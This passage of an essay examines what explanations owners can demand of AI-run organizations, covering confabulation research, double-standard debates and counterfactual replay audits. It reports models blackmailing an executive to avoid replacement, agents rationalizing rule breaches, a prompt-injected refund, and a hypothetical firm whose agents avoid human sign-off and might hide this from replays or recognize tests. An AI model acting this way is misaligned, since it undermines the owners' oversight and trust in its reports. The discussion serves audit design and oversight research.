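Handing work to a second agent can also help, if that agent checks the first one's work. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model that could see its own earlier answer tended to stick to it. When told that the earlier answer came from a different model, it switched answers 33.2% of the time, about as often as when it could not see the earlier answer at all (31.3%). A reviewing agent may therefore be less likely to stick to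 a bad decision than the agent that made it. The reviewer should get the original record, since a summary may have left out the cause of the decision.

### People and models compared

| Test | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reported with estimated weights | 0.57 to 0.86 | 0.40 to 0.54, or 0.70 to 0.75 after training |
| Swapped choices they failed to notice | 91% | At most 1.5% for nine models, 4% to 33% for six |
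| Credited a hint that had led to their answer | Just under a third | 1% to 31% for nine models, 55% and 71% for two |

Only the swapped-choice figures come from a single study of both people and models. The human figure in the last row is from Maier's experiment with the two cords, where participants faced persistent questioning. Most of the models in the first two rows are older than those in the third. On this evidence, untrained models have no better access to their reasons than people do, and they do worse on the weights. Training narrows the gap, and a researcher can sometimes check a model's report against its internal workings, which nobody can do with the insurance manager.

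Honesty is harder to compare, because a false report may be a confabulation or a pretext. A model's chain of thought can help to tell which. If it mentions a hint that the answer then omits, the model at least had the information available, and an investigator can show this without outside evidence such as an email to a friend. Developers could easily destroy this evidence by training models directly on their chains of thought. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider such training unsafe for advanced models, because it could teach them to deceive.

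Models have a clear advantage over people in the records they leave. The lab's message to Luna and Luna's policy on lateness both survived word for word, whereas a manager's memory of a remark her boss made in March would be far less reliable. But the records include only what was written as text, and the example of a model adding 36 and 59 shows how much of its reasoning may never be written down.

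Models are also easier to retest than people. Rastogi set his models always to choose the most likely next word, and when he repeated 1,264 questions unchanged, he got the same choice every time. In everyday use, most models pick words partly at random, so the same question can bring a different answer and a different explanation (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). A single repeat proves little under those conditions, which is why Zhou and colleagues asked each question four more times. Retesting also requires access to the same version of the model. Young got a different result on DeepSeek-R1 than Chen's team had, and one of his explanations was that the company serving the model might have updated it since their test.

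## Should AI-run organizations be held to a higher standard than human ones?

The argument against asking AI-run organizations for true reasons rests on an unstated premise that people may fairly demand no more of these organizations than they tolerate from human ones. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) defend a similar view in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They suspect that governments set an unrealistically high standard for decision-making software because people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Several philosophers have since tried to answer the article.

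One of their targets is a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee thought it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It wanted regulators in fields such as law, medicine and finance to have the power to insist on more transparent systems, even if those were less accurate.

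Zerilli and colleagues reply that the people who work in these fields cannot meet that standard either. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then look for an old case that supports it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility. Judges often say how much weight they gave each factor when sentencing, but nobody can see how they arrived at those weights.

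Zerilli and colleagues also propose what to ask for instead, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. Saying that Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house is an explanation of the last kind, and a description of her brain cells would be no use to her friends. Officials explain their decisions this way too, so Zerilli and colleagues think that software should give roughly this kind of explanation. In one of their examples, a car insurer's program tells a driver that she would have paid the lowest price if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

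The article's example gives the result of a counterfactual test, which is more than most officials could offer. An official who says "you drive too much at night" is reporting what she believes influenced her. The article asks for explanations that sound like human ones, but its example would tell the driver more about the cause than the official's explanation would.

### Why people think they understand a judge

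Experiments support the claim that people overrate human transparency. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked about 400 people online how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm assesses whether a prisoner will reoffend. Two similar experiments compared a recruiter and a radiologist with algorithms doing the same work. Half the participants had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding from 1 to 7, while the others gave their rating first.

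| Who made the decision | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing prisoners | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing job applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People felt they understood human decision-makers much better than algorithms until they had to explain how the humans made decisions. The gap in felt understanding between the judge and the algorithm then shrank from about 1.4 points to 0.2, though the recruiter kept a lead of 0.8.

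Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would decide and assume that another person does the same. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict reoffending and others that ordinary people find it very difficult. Participants told it was easy lost 1.38 points of confidence in their understanding of the judge when they explained her decisions, while those told it was difficult lost only 0.48. The same information made no significant difference to their confidence about the algorithm. In another experiment, participants who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist no longer overrated their understanding of radiologists more than their understanding of algorithms.

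These ratings measure confidence, and someone can understand a process fairly well without being able to describe it. The participants also had no information about how the particular judge or algorithm worked. Still, the result fits Nisbett and Bellows's study of the job application, where outsiders predicted the readers' explanations better than they predicted the real influences. People who picture themselves as the judge may be good at guessing her stated reasons and mistake this for knowing her true ones.

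Bonezzi and colleagues ask whether people hold algorithms to an unjustifiably high standard. Their experiments cannot answer that question, because people may equally be holding judges to too low a standard.

### Familiar and unfamiliar minds

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that human opacity is less dangerous than that of software, though he doesn't dispute that humans are just as opaque. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar conditions, so their hidden workings are much alike and people have had a long time to learn what to expect from them. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and pursue whatever goals their developers set. Hill writes that no human official will decide to turn the universe into paper clips, but some researchers fear that an AI system might choose something like that as a strange way of following its instructions.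 He also worries that software will find new ways to discriminate and new ways to hide it.

Hill says the difference would disappear if there were only one kind of AI, which changed as slowly as people do and had become equally predictable. He would also refuse to trust a new kind of human who was as varied and changeable as AI, so he is not prejudiced in favour of humans. Zerilli and colleagues likewise think the standard should depend on what is at stake, whoever makes the decision. Much of their disagreement with Hill is therefore about facts.

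Some of the facts support Hill. *From Plausible to Actionable* reports that equally accurate models can explain their decisions very differently, and that prompts which look almost identical to a person can lead to different predictions. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, an error that few café owners would have thought to guard against. But human decision-makers are less uniform than Hill suggests. In the study of 108 large American employers, some favoured men and others favoured women. A single version of a model may also be more consistent than a manager, until its developer replaces it.

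Hill's argument less clearly supports asking for better explanations. He fears that an AI system will give plausible, human-sounding explanations that disguise what it is doing. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) similarly warns that people who mistake a model's after-the-fact explanation for its reasoning may fail to notice that the model is pursuing the wrong goals. Anyone who shares this fear should want evidence other than the system's own account, such as tests of what it does in unusual cases. They might also want to limit what the system is allowed to do, which requires no explanation.

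### When beliefs and desires explain too little

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, object to the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent a wrong reading to the system that automatically adjusted the aircraft's angle. An engineer who wants to prevent another crash needs to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down is true, but it leaves out that fact about the design.

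Günther and Kasirzadeh admit that design can matter in explaining people too. For example, some neurological disorders make patients swear involuntarily, and a doctor would attribute the swearing to the disorder. But nobody knows enough about the brain to explain most human decisions this way, whereas people design software and can usually examine and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for an algorithm's decisions than for another person's, and should by default hold the algorithm to a higher standard. They would make exceptions where the higher standard did too much harm, for instance by preventing a breakthrough.

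The Boeing example makes the case look easier than it is. Günther and Kasirzadeh are right that engineers can inspect a neural network more easily than a brain, but the network's structure does not explain a particular decision, and attempts to trace the calculations behind a decision often fail even in a small model. The example is more useful for designing a whole organization. If an AI purchasing agent relies on one supplier's price list and the list is wrong, the owner needs to know that the agent relied on it, and she can find that out without looking inside the model.

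Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns what they call proper black boxes. They imagine a network that takes 1,200 features of a picture and decides whether it shows a dog. The network might rely on a combination of pixels that people have no word for, such as one value raised to the seventh power and divided by the cube of another. Knowing that the answer would have changed if a certain pixel had been blue would be little help in predicting the answer for the next picture. Software that translates the network's workings into ordinary words might get them wrong, and nobody could check. That would leave only an explanation of the network's design.

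This argument covers fewer cases than it may seem to. The reasons that language models produce in words help somewhat in predicting what the models will do, so an agent like Luna is at least not a complete black box. And if a firm cannot tell an applicant, in terms he understands, why its network rejected him, a technical description will not help him much. In his case, the argument is a better reason to keep such networks away from decisions about people than to demand more explanation of them.

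### Do people live up to the reasons they give?

People who give a reason for a decision commit themselves to acting on it later, even if the reason was mistaken. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that they tend to keep that commitment, partly because others will criticize them for being inconsistent. A reason that didn't explain the first decision can therefore explain later ones. He thinks this sometimes makes people more transparent than software.

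In Peters's contrasting example, one program predicts that a prisoner will reoffend, and a second program attributes the prediction to the prisoner's age. The first program actually relied on ethnicity, which correlates with age in the records. The second program only observes the first and cannot change it, so the explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices. A human official who gave age as the reason would probably begin to give age more attention.

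As evidence, Peters cites follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about how they had rated a political statement, and many accepted the new opinion and defended it. A week later they still held it, especially if they had given reasons for it. This shows that giving reasons can make an opinion stick, but not that people apply their reasons consistently to new cases, which is what an applicant would want to know.

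Peters also infers that people mostly live up to their reasons, since accusations of inconsistency are rare. But they may be rare because few people see enough decisions to notice an inconsistency. The man with the regional accent did not know that the insurance manager had hired someone with just as little experience that week. When volunteers chose a police chief, their idea of what the job required changed to suit the candidate.

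Even if Peters is right about people, his argument applies to programs that cannot influence the decisions they explain, and an AI agent may be different. If it can read the reasons it gave last month, they may shape what it does next, though Luna's forgotten attendance policy shows that this can fail. An owner could have software remind the agent of its earlier reasons or reject decisions that conflict with them. Peters does not consider such arrangements because he confines his argument to a single person and a single system. He does warn that people who hear a machine give a reason are likely to assume, as they would with a person, that it will act accordingly in future, and that somebody should tell them if it will not. That warning would apply to any agent without these safeguards.

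### A duty to the person affected

Some philosophers base the demand for explanation on a duty of due consideration. Whoever decides on a person's job or parole owes it to her to weigh the relevant facts and ignore the rest. If nobody can tell what an AI system relied on, nobody can be confident that it met this duty.

The duty applies to people too, and the insurance manager failed in it when she let an accent count. It therefore supports a higher standard for everyone, unless AI makes the duty harder to fulfil, as it may in an AI-run organization. A firm that delegates hiring to a manager gives the duty to someone who can understand it and be blamed for neglecting it. If software cannot have duties, the duty remains with the human principals, who may never see the applicant's file. They can fulfil it only by making sure that the system considers applicants properly, and for that they need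 evidence of what influences its decisions.

### When nobody is in the room

Much recent writing still assumes that a human makes the final decision. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) says people should expect "justification to an extent", and that the aim for now is to let those who use an AI system explain their own decisions. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025) is stricter. It calls for systems whose logic is intelligible both to the officials they advise and to the people affected, and says judges and lawyers need a basic understanding of how the systems work. Neither proposal is easy to apply to an organization where software advises other software. Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation before the worker lost his job, so someone could still explain the dismissal as a human decision. An organization making thousands of decisions a day would not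 have such a person for most of them.

Size alone does not justify a special standard for AI. Zerilli and colleagues point out that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that a human who can send an army to war should also have to meet a stricter standard than one who can't. But a large organization that uses one model everywhere may repeat the same error everywhere. Suppose one in five managers would reject a man for his accent, and he applies to ten branches with different managers. On average two reject him for it, and the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million (0.2 to the tenth power). If a single AI model decides for all ten branches and has a one-in-five chance of rejecting him for his accent, he still loses two jobs on average, but the chance that he loses all ten rises to one in five.

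The example exaggerates the contrast, since managers at the same firm share some prejudices and a model may not treat every application alike. A shared error is also easier to correct, because the owner can fix it in every branch at once. Existing AI-run organizations are too few and too small to show how often such errors occur or how long they last. If the risk is real, explaining each decision to the person affected will not be enough, because a rejected applicant cannot see the other decisions. *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* similarly argues that transparency about individual decisions can miss harm to groups and to society.

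An AI-run organization may also have fewer people who can object. At the Stockholm café, the staff objected to the eggs. A clerk who thinks her firm dismisses people unfairly can complain to her union or talk to a journalist. Replacing the clerk with another copy of the model that made the dismissals removes that check.

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that human checks are worth so much. They cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger jump a photocopier queue when she gave a reason, even the empty reason that she had to make copies. They concede that a queue differs from a committee. They also argue that people need the threat of dismissal or disgrace only because their motives can lead them astray, and that software has no such motives. This conclusion is too hasty for an agent told by its owners to maximize profit, since it may treat workers badly for the same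 reason a greedy manager would.

Some checks could survive without human staff. Peters mentions the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's argument that institutions can make up for the limits of individual minds through norms and social checks. An AI-run organization could adopt some of these, such as fixing its hiring criteria before it sees the applicants. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) proposes teams of different AI models, so that one may raise a doubt that another missed. This is a promising substitute for the clerk only if the disagreements reach somebody who can act on them. People outside the organization can still send it fictitious job applications, as the economists did, and if a single model is in charge, they would need to study only one decision-maker.

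### Cheaper records

Some demands that would be unreasonable for a human institution are reasonable for an AI-run one because they are much easier to meet. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) recommends that every system log the input data, the algorithm version and any human intervention for each decision. For Luna's dismissal of the shop worker, such a log would have recorded the lab's message asking whether he was the right fit. It would also have shown which model was running the shop. To get the equivalent for the insurance manager, the firm would have to record her conversations all week.

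Holding people to the same standard would be intrusive as well as expensive. Günther and Kasirzadeh suggest in a footnote that a double standard might be fair because people have a right to privacy and machines do not. An owner who reads her AI purchasing agent's messages does not violate its privacy or the kind of independence that American courts protect in officials, though she should still protect any personal details about workers and customers.

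Records that are easy to keep justify a higher standard for AI-run organizations only for what they contain, which does not include a model's internal calculations. The owner can keep all the records and investigate only the decisions that someone challenges.

### Whether the standard differs and what it contains

The dispute over the double standard mixes two separate questions. One is whether AI-run organizations should meet a higher standard than human ones, and the other is what any standard should require, such as a true reason, a justifying reason or merely an adequate record. Zerilli and colleagues want the same standard for both, and would have it require the sort of reasons people ordinarily give. The Lords committee wanted more from machines. One could also hold that everybody should meet the same, much higher standard, so that a large human employer would have to test its own hiring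 for bias.

Some recent work is mainly about what the standard should contain. *Justifiability and AI* defends a requirement that an algorithm be justifiable, drawing on the distinction between motivating and normative reasons. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* goes further and says that reasons given in science and policy are not, and should not be, presented as reports of how anybody actually thought. That is convincing for a mathematical proof, whose validity depends only on its steps. It is less convincing for a rejected job applicant, because a sound case for hiring someone else does not tell him whether he lost the job because of his accent.

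The law has begun to treat human and AI decision-makers differently. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to give the organizations that use them enough information to understand the systems. These duties have been postponed to December 2027, and according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), they start on 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products. Zerilli and colleagues might not object, since they allow one exception to their rule. If AI became considerably more accurate and less biased than people, they think a stricter standard would probably be justified, because there would be little point in adopting software that was no better.

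A more immediate objection to the fifth step of the argument is that people excuse human institutions largely because those institutions cannot do better. A court will accept a motorist's guess at his speed because he has nothing better to offer, but it expects a haulage company to produce its lorry's speed recorder data. Similarly, the insurance manager is excused because she cannot repeat her decision with a different accent, but a firm that can run the same model on the same file twice does not have that excuse. The excuse does apply to AI-run organizations where they are no better placed than she is, as with the calculations inside a model, though it does not follow that they may use the model for every decision.

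## What weaker standard could an AI-run organization be asked to meet?

An owner who accepts that she cannot have the full true reason for every decision still has to choose what to ask of an AI-run organization. She could set any of five standards, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

- (a) The stated reason would justify the decision.
- (b) The organization recorded that reason when it made the decision.
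- (c) The reason fits the organization's other decisions and predicts its next ones.
- (d) The reason passes a counterfactual test.
- (e) The reason is the true reason.

Whichever she chooses, she should keep asking for (a) as well, because the real reason for a decision can still be a bad one. A firm that drops a supplier because the supplier's director once criticized the firm, and admits it, meets (e) but not (a).

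An example shows how the standards differ. Suppose AI agents run a firm that buys parts for factories, and its owners have told it to keep costs low and deliveries prompt. A bracket maker has delivered four of its last ten orders late. A month ago, it also announced that it would accept large orders only if a human at the firm approved them. The firm drops the bracket maker and tells its owners that late deliveries were the reason.

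### A good reason on file

Standard (a) requires only that late deliveries be a good ground for dropping a supplier, which they are. Someone who knows the owners' instructions can easily apply it by reading the explanation and checking that the deliveries were late. This will catch a false claim or a bad policy, but not confabulation or pretext, because an agent that knows its instructions can find a suitable reason for almost any decision.

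*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that agents tend to explain themselves by citing the rules they followed, but when they struggle to finish a task within the rules, they tend to defend what they did, for instance by treating a rule as flexible or the case as exceptional. These defenses are still fluent and plausible but contain less information about how the agent decided. Standard (a) would accept many of them. It would expose an organization with aims its owners never set only if the organization stated those aims.

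Standard (b) also requires the reason to be recorded when the decision is made. Courts ask roughly (a) and (b) of public bodies, and meeting (b) as well as (a) mostly takes more storage. The agents' log from the day of the decision notes that four of ten orders were late and recommends ending the contract, so the firm meets the standard. The log rules out that an agent made up the reason after the bracket maker complained, but it does not show that the reason affected the decision.

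*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the reasons that models write down while deciding influence their decisions. In the scenario, an AI agent learns from company emails that an executive is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by blackmailing him, and their chains of thought include remarks such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models. They cut each one off before a given sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times.

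Removing the remarks about survival was easy and barely changed what the models did. The sentences in which they planned the blackmail had more effect. An investigator who read only the log would have concluded that the agent acted to save itself, and would probably have been wrong. Macar and colleagues add that their method does not look inside the models, so they can't tell from it whether self-preservation influenced the models without appearing in what they wrote.

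A model may also decide before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether it would use a tool before its visible reasoning began. When they altered that activity to reverse the choice, the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice. A log can therefore list the reasoning before the decision even when the model decided first.

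### A reason that predicts

Standard (c) compares the reason with what the organization does elsewhere. Suppose six other suppliers were late at least as often as the bracket maker, and the firm kept them all. Late deliveries then look doubtful as the reason for dropping the bracket maker. The firm may answer that the other six were cheaper. The owners can check the prices. They can also write down which suppliers the firm would drop next quarter if this new reason were true, then see whether it drops them.

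This takes little work if the firm keeps its records, though someone has to find comparable cases. It can expose confabulation and pretext, but only where there are enough similar decisions. It can reveal an unwanted aim if the owners notice what the dropped suppliers have in common. In this case they could not see a pattern, because no other supplier has yet asked for a human signature.

Researchers have measured how well AI explanations support such predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two tests. In forward simulation, someone predicts a model's answer from the question and the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, someone sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the question.

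*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used the second test on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases, most of them from real data, concerned questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. The explanations corrected 11% to 37% of the wrong predictions that five other models made without seeing them, but this raised accuracy by only 4 to 11 percentage points. For example, if predictors are right 70% of the time, a rise to 79% corrects 30% of their mistakes.

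For each model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one case, a car had to either drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 drove on, and explained that with equal numbers it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The explanation of the first choice met standard (a), but a single comparison showed that the model did not consistently follow the rule it had given.

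Training can make explanations better guides to behaviour, but perhaps only in the kinds of cases used in training. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for chains of thought that let a second model predict their answers to changed questions. When the change was a planted suggestion, such as a professor's supposed opinion, the score for detecting its influence rose by 35 points. When another model wrote more general changes, such as asking for the least instead of the most, accuracy rose by about 2 points. The gains also did not carry over to suggestions against an answer. If owners always run the same check, their organization may therefore just learn to pass it.

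### Running the decision again

Standard (d) requires an experiment. If the firm kept everything its agents read, the owners can restore that record, have the same agents decide again, and then repeat this with one fact changed. Agents choose their words partly at random, so the owners run each version 200 times.

| Version of the case (invented) | Times the firm dropped the supplier | Share |
|---|---|---|
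| As it happened | 190 of 200 | 95% |
| Deliveries changed to on time | 184 of 200 | 92% |
| Demand for human sign-off removed | 22 of 200 | 11% |

The first row is a control. If the firm had dropped the supplier in only 60 of the 200 unchanged runs, chance would be part of the explanation. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a method with a similar control. It restores an agent's situation just before a particular action, then compares runs that continue from a replacement action with runs that continue from the original. Without the control, an investigator might credit the replacement with a change that came from rerunning the agent.

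Making the deliveries punctual lowered the share by three points. With 200 runs of each version, a gap of up to about five points could easily arise by chance, so the late deliveries may have made no difference. Removing the demand for a signature lowered the share by 84 points. The firm meets (a) and (b) but fails (d).

The firm might object that late deliveries would have been enough on their own and that the other cause only hid their effect. The third row rules that out in most cases, because deliveries were still late in those runs and the firm nearly always kept the supplier.

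The owners have learned that the firm avoids a supplier that requires a human signature, but they do not yet know why. The agents may be avoiding the delay, since the owners asked for prompt deliveries. Or they may prefer to work without human checks, an aim nobody gave them. To find out, the owners can replace the human signature with one from a second AI system that takes equally long. If the firm still drops the supplier, the delay is probably the cause. If it keeps the supplier, the agents were probably avoiding human checks, which is a more serious problem.

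The experiment alone can't show whether the explanation was a confabulation or a pretext, though the agents' chains of thought might.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest real counterpart. It describes an AI investigator that finds odd behaviour in other models and looks for its cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program in which the command randomNum(10, 2) produces whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 tries, but in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the command's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

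Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. By those thresholds, the demand for a signature had an effect and the late deliveries had none. Karvonen and colleagues treat the results of the edits as facts, but not the investigator's explanations of them, many of which they expect to be partly wrong. Owners would do well to do the same and keep the table of results even if they doubt the explanations that come with it.

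In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on shopping agents. They showed three models a page of eight products and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All three models favoured the top row, much as shoppers favoured the stockings on the right. GPT-4.1 also preferred the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the two in the middle. Telling a model to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 such trials with 17 models, so the method can work on a large scale.

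An agent may also act without the evidence it should depend on. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents on 43 cases with one decisive record made unavailable. The agents became 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but still acted in about half of the runs. An agent that cited that record as its reason for acting would often have been wrong.

Reading the log is a poor substitute for such experiments. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads a message containing hidden instructions, decides to give a refund, and then issues it. Issuing the refund looks like the cause of the failure, but the agent had made the decision one step earlier. When AI judges were asked to read such transcripts and name the step that caused a failure, the best were right about 14% of the time.

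Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of one investigation, with 5 to 15 edits, at about $1 to $2. A purchasing decision with months of correspondence would cost more, and a firm that made 3,000 decisions a day would probably test only a sample. Suppose it tested 30 a day and 2% of all its decisions rested on a hidden cause. There would be a 55% chance that a day's sample included none of those decisions (0.98 to the 30th power), and a 5% chance that five days of samples included none. To detect a hidden cause, the owners would still have to vary the right fact. They could also test in full any decision that somebody challenged.

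### The true reason, and the five compared

Standard (e) asks for everything that caused the decision, including causes that nobody thought to vary and causes inside the model. No known method provides that reliably. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. A more capable model was no better at predicting whether a given edit would change the first model's behaviour when it had the tools than when it had only the transcript. The descriptions usually covered both the feature and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions included the causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one.

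| Standard | Cost | Catches confabulation? | Catches pretext? | Catches aims the principals did not set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The reason would justify the decision | Reading the reason and checking its facts | No | No | Only if the organization states them |
| (b) It dates from the decision | Storing records | Only if it arose later | Only if it arose later | No |
| (c) It fits other decisions and predicts the next | Finding enough similar cases | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, if they leave a pattern |
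| (d) It passes a counterfactual test | Full records, the same model and many reruns | Usually, if the stated reason made no difference | Usually, unless the agents recognise the test | Often, if someone varies the right fact |
| (e) It is the true reason | No reliable method exists | Yes | Yes | For that decision, yes |

The entries for (e) describe what it would catch if somebody could apply it.

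### What a replay leaves out

A replay contains only what somebody recorded. Suppose the firm's agent had phoned the bracket maker before deciding. In a rerun the agent may ask a different question, and nobody knows what the bracket maker would have answered. Shah's method avoids this problem by using simulated tools, and it doesn't cover real tools with lasting effects. In the draft *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) proposes that firms save whatever an agent read from outside and when it was read. Firms would also label every tool by whether it is safe to run again, since a replay must not send a second payment.

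The owners also have to change the fact everywhere it appears. The late deliveries would appear in the order log, in emails from factory managers and in the agents' own summaries. If the owners changed only the log, the agents could still read about the delays in the emails, and the 184 would be weak evidence about the role of lateness.

Firms also replace their models. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the bottom row of the page, while the official release preferred the top row. If the purchasing firm has updated its model since it dropped the bracket maker, a rerun shows only what the new model would do.

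Even an unchanged model may behave differently on different equipment. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and gave 80 different answers, because the number of other requests the computers were handling varied. Mahale concludes that a replay is valid only with the same model, software and hardware. He also notes that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act will require providers to keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for as little as six months. He would keep both for ten years. No provider has yet tried his proposals.

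Causes can also combine. Shah tested this with a made-up process that fails only if two steps both go wrong, which each does 30% of the time. After a failure, redoing either step alone prevents it 70% of the time. The two effects add up to 140%, but redoing both steps prevents the failure only 91% of the time. Shah therefore uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It averages the effect of redoing a step when the other step is still wrong (70 percentage points) and when the agent has also redone the other step (21 points). Each step gets 45.5 points, so the two shares add up to 91.

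The bracket maker's owners could start with a fourth version, in which deliveries were on time and the demand was absent. If the firm then dropped the supplier in almost none of the 200 runs, late deliveries would probably explain most of the 22 cases in the table.

Something can influence a decision and still have a measured effect of zero. Mahale describes a document that supports approving a loan but also prompts a later check to raise an objection, so the two effects can cancel out. In his simplified model, a decisive step showed an effect of exactly zero in about one run in ten. His calculations and Shah's also gave different answers about which step was to blame in 52 of 60 runs, because Shah looks for the last step at which a different choice would still have changed the outcome, while Mahale looks for the step whose own action made the most difference. An owner who asks which agent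 was responsible should say which of these she means.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can skew results either way, since a model may behave well because it thinks it is being watched, or badly because it believes that nothing it does is real. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned it might be in a test in about 9% of the transcripts from one evaluation. Evidence on how much such suspicion matters is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which models that voiced suspicion often behaved more safely, but also an experiment in which adding or removing such remarks changed the answers little or not at all.

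Replaying a real decision should reduce this problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many tests of dangerous behaviour involve high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet do, so a model could reasonably suspect it is being tested. The unchanged record of the bracket maker is what the agents saw on the day. An edited version could still look odd, and an agent with a live internet connection could notice the wrong date.

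### Is this the demand for true reasons again?

One could object that (d) is the same standard as (e), because a counterfactual test checks exactly what makes a reason true, and that if true reasons are too much to ask, so is (d).

A reason that passes (d) is probably a true reason, as the objection says. But (d) covers one named reason, while (e) requires the complete account. If the firm had dropped the supplier in 120 of the 200 runs with punctual deliveries, instead of 184, late deliveries would have been a real cause. The firm would then have passed (d) even though the demand for a signature mattered more.

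Standard (d) also avoids the main difficulty with asking people for their true reasons, because it does not depend on the agents' ability to report their own reasons. The owners can instead rerun the decision, at least while the firm keeps the model and the record. Whether it is fair to ask for something a human firm could not do depends on the dispute over double standards.

A firm that fails (d) has not necessarily lied, and it can fix this by correcting its explanation. It would tell the owners that it dropped the bracket maker because of the demand for a signature. They could then apply (a) to that reason, and they might well decide that it was a bad one. The owners should not treat a single failure as final, because an honest firm would also fail if two causes had each been enough to produce the decision. It would keep failing until the owners removed both.

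### Would a deceptive organization pass?

The opposite objection is that any standard short of (e) lets a deceptive organization pass. A firm that wanted to avoid human oversight could name a real but minor cause. Its agents could keep the demand for a signature out of the record so nobody would think to vary it, or they could recognise a replay and behave well until it ended. Karvonen and colleagues concede that a clean edit cannot test some causes, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested drove a model's behaviour.

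All of this is possible, and a more capable system would do it better. But requiring (e) would not help, because the owners cannot check it. A deceptive firm would claim to have given its true reasons, and the owners would again have to judge whether the explanation sounded right.

The owners can make deception harder under (d) by keeping the test out of the agents' control. Software that the agents cannot alter should write the record. Mahale suggests storing a digital fingerprint of every input and output, which would reveal later changes. The owners, or an auditor they hire, should hold the copies and choose which facts to vary without telling the agents. They should also compare the replays with the firm's live decisions. If the firm keeps suppliers in replays but drops similar ones in practice, the replays are missing something or the agents are recognising the replays.

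An agent that behaves well whenever someone might replay its decision does most of what its owners want, until it finds a way to act without leaving a record. Owners worried about that risk also need rules they can enforce without knowing the agent's reasons. For example, they could forbid the firm to drop a supplier that has asked for a human signature until an owner approves the decision.
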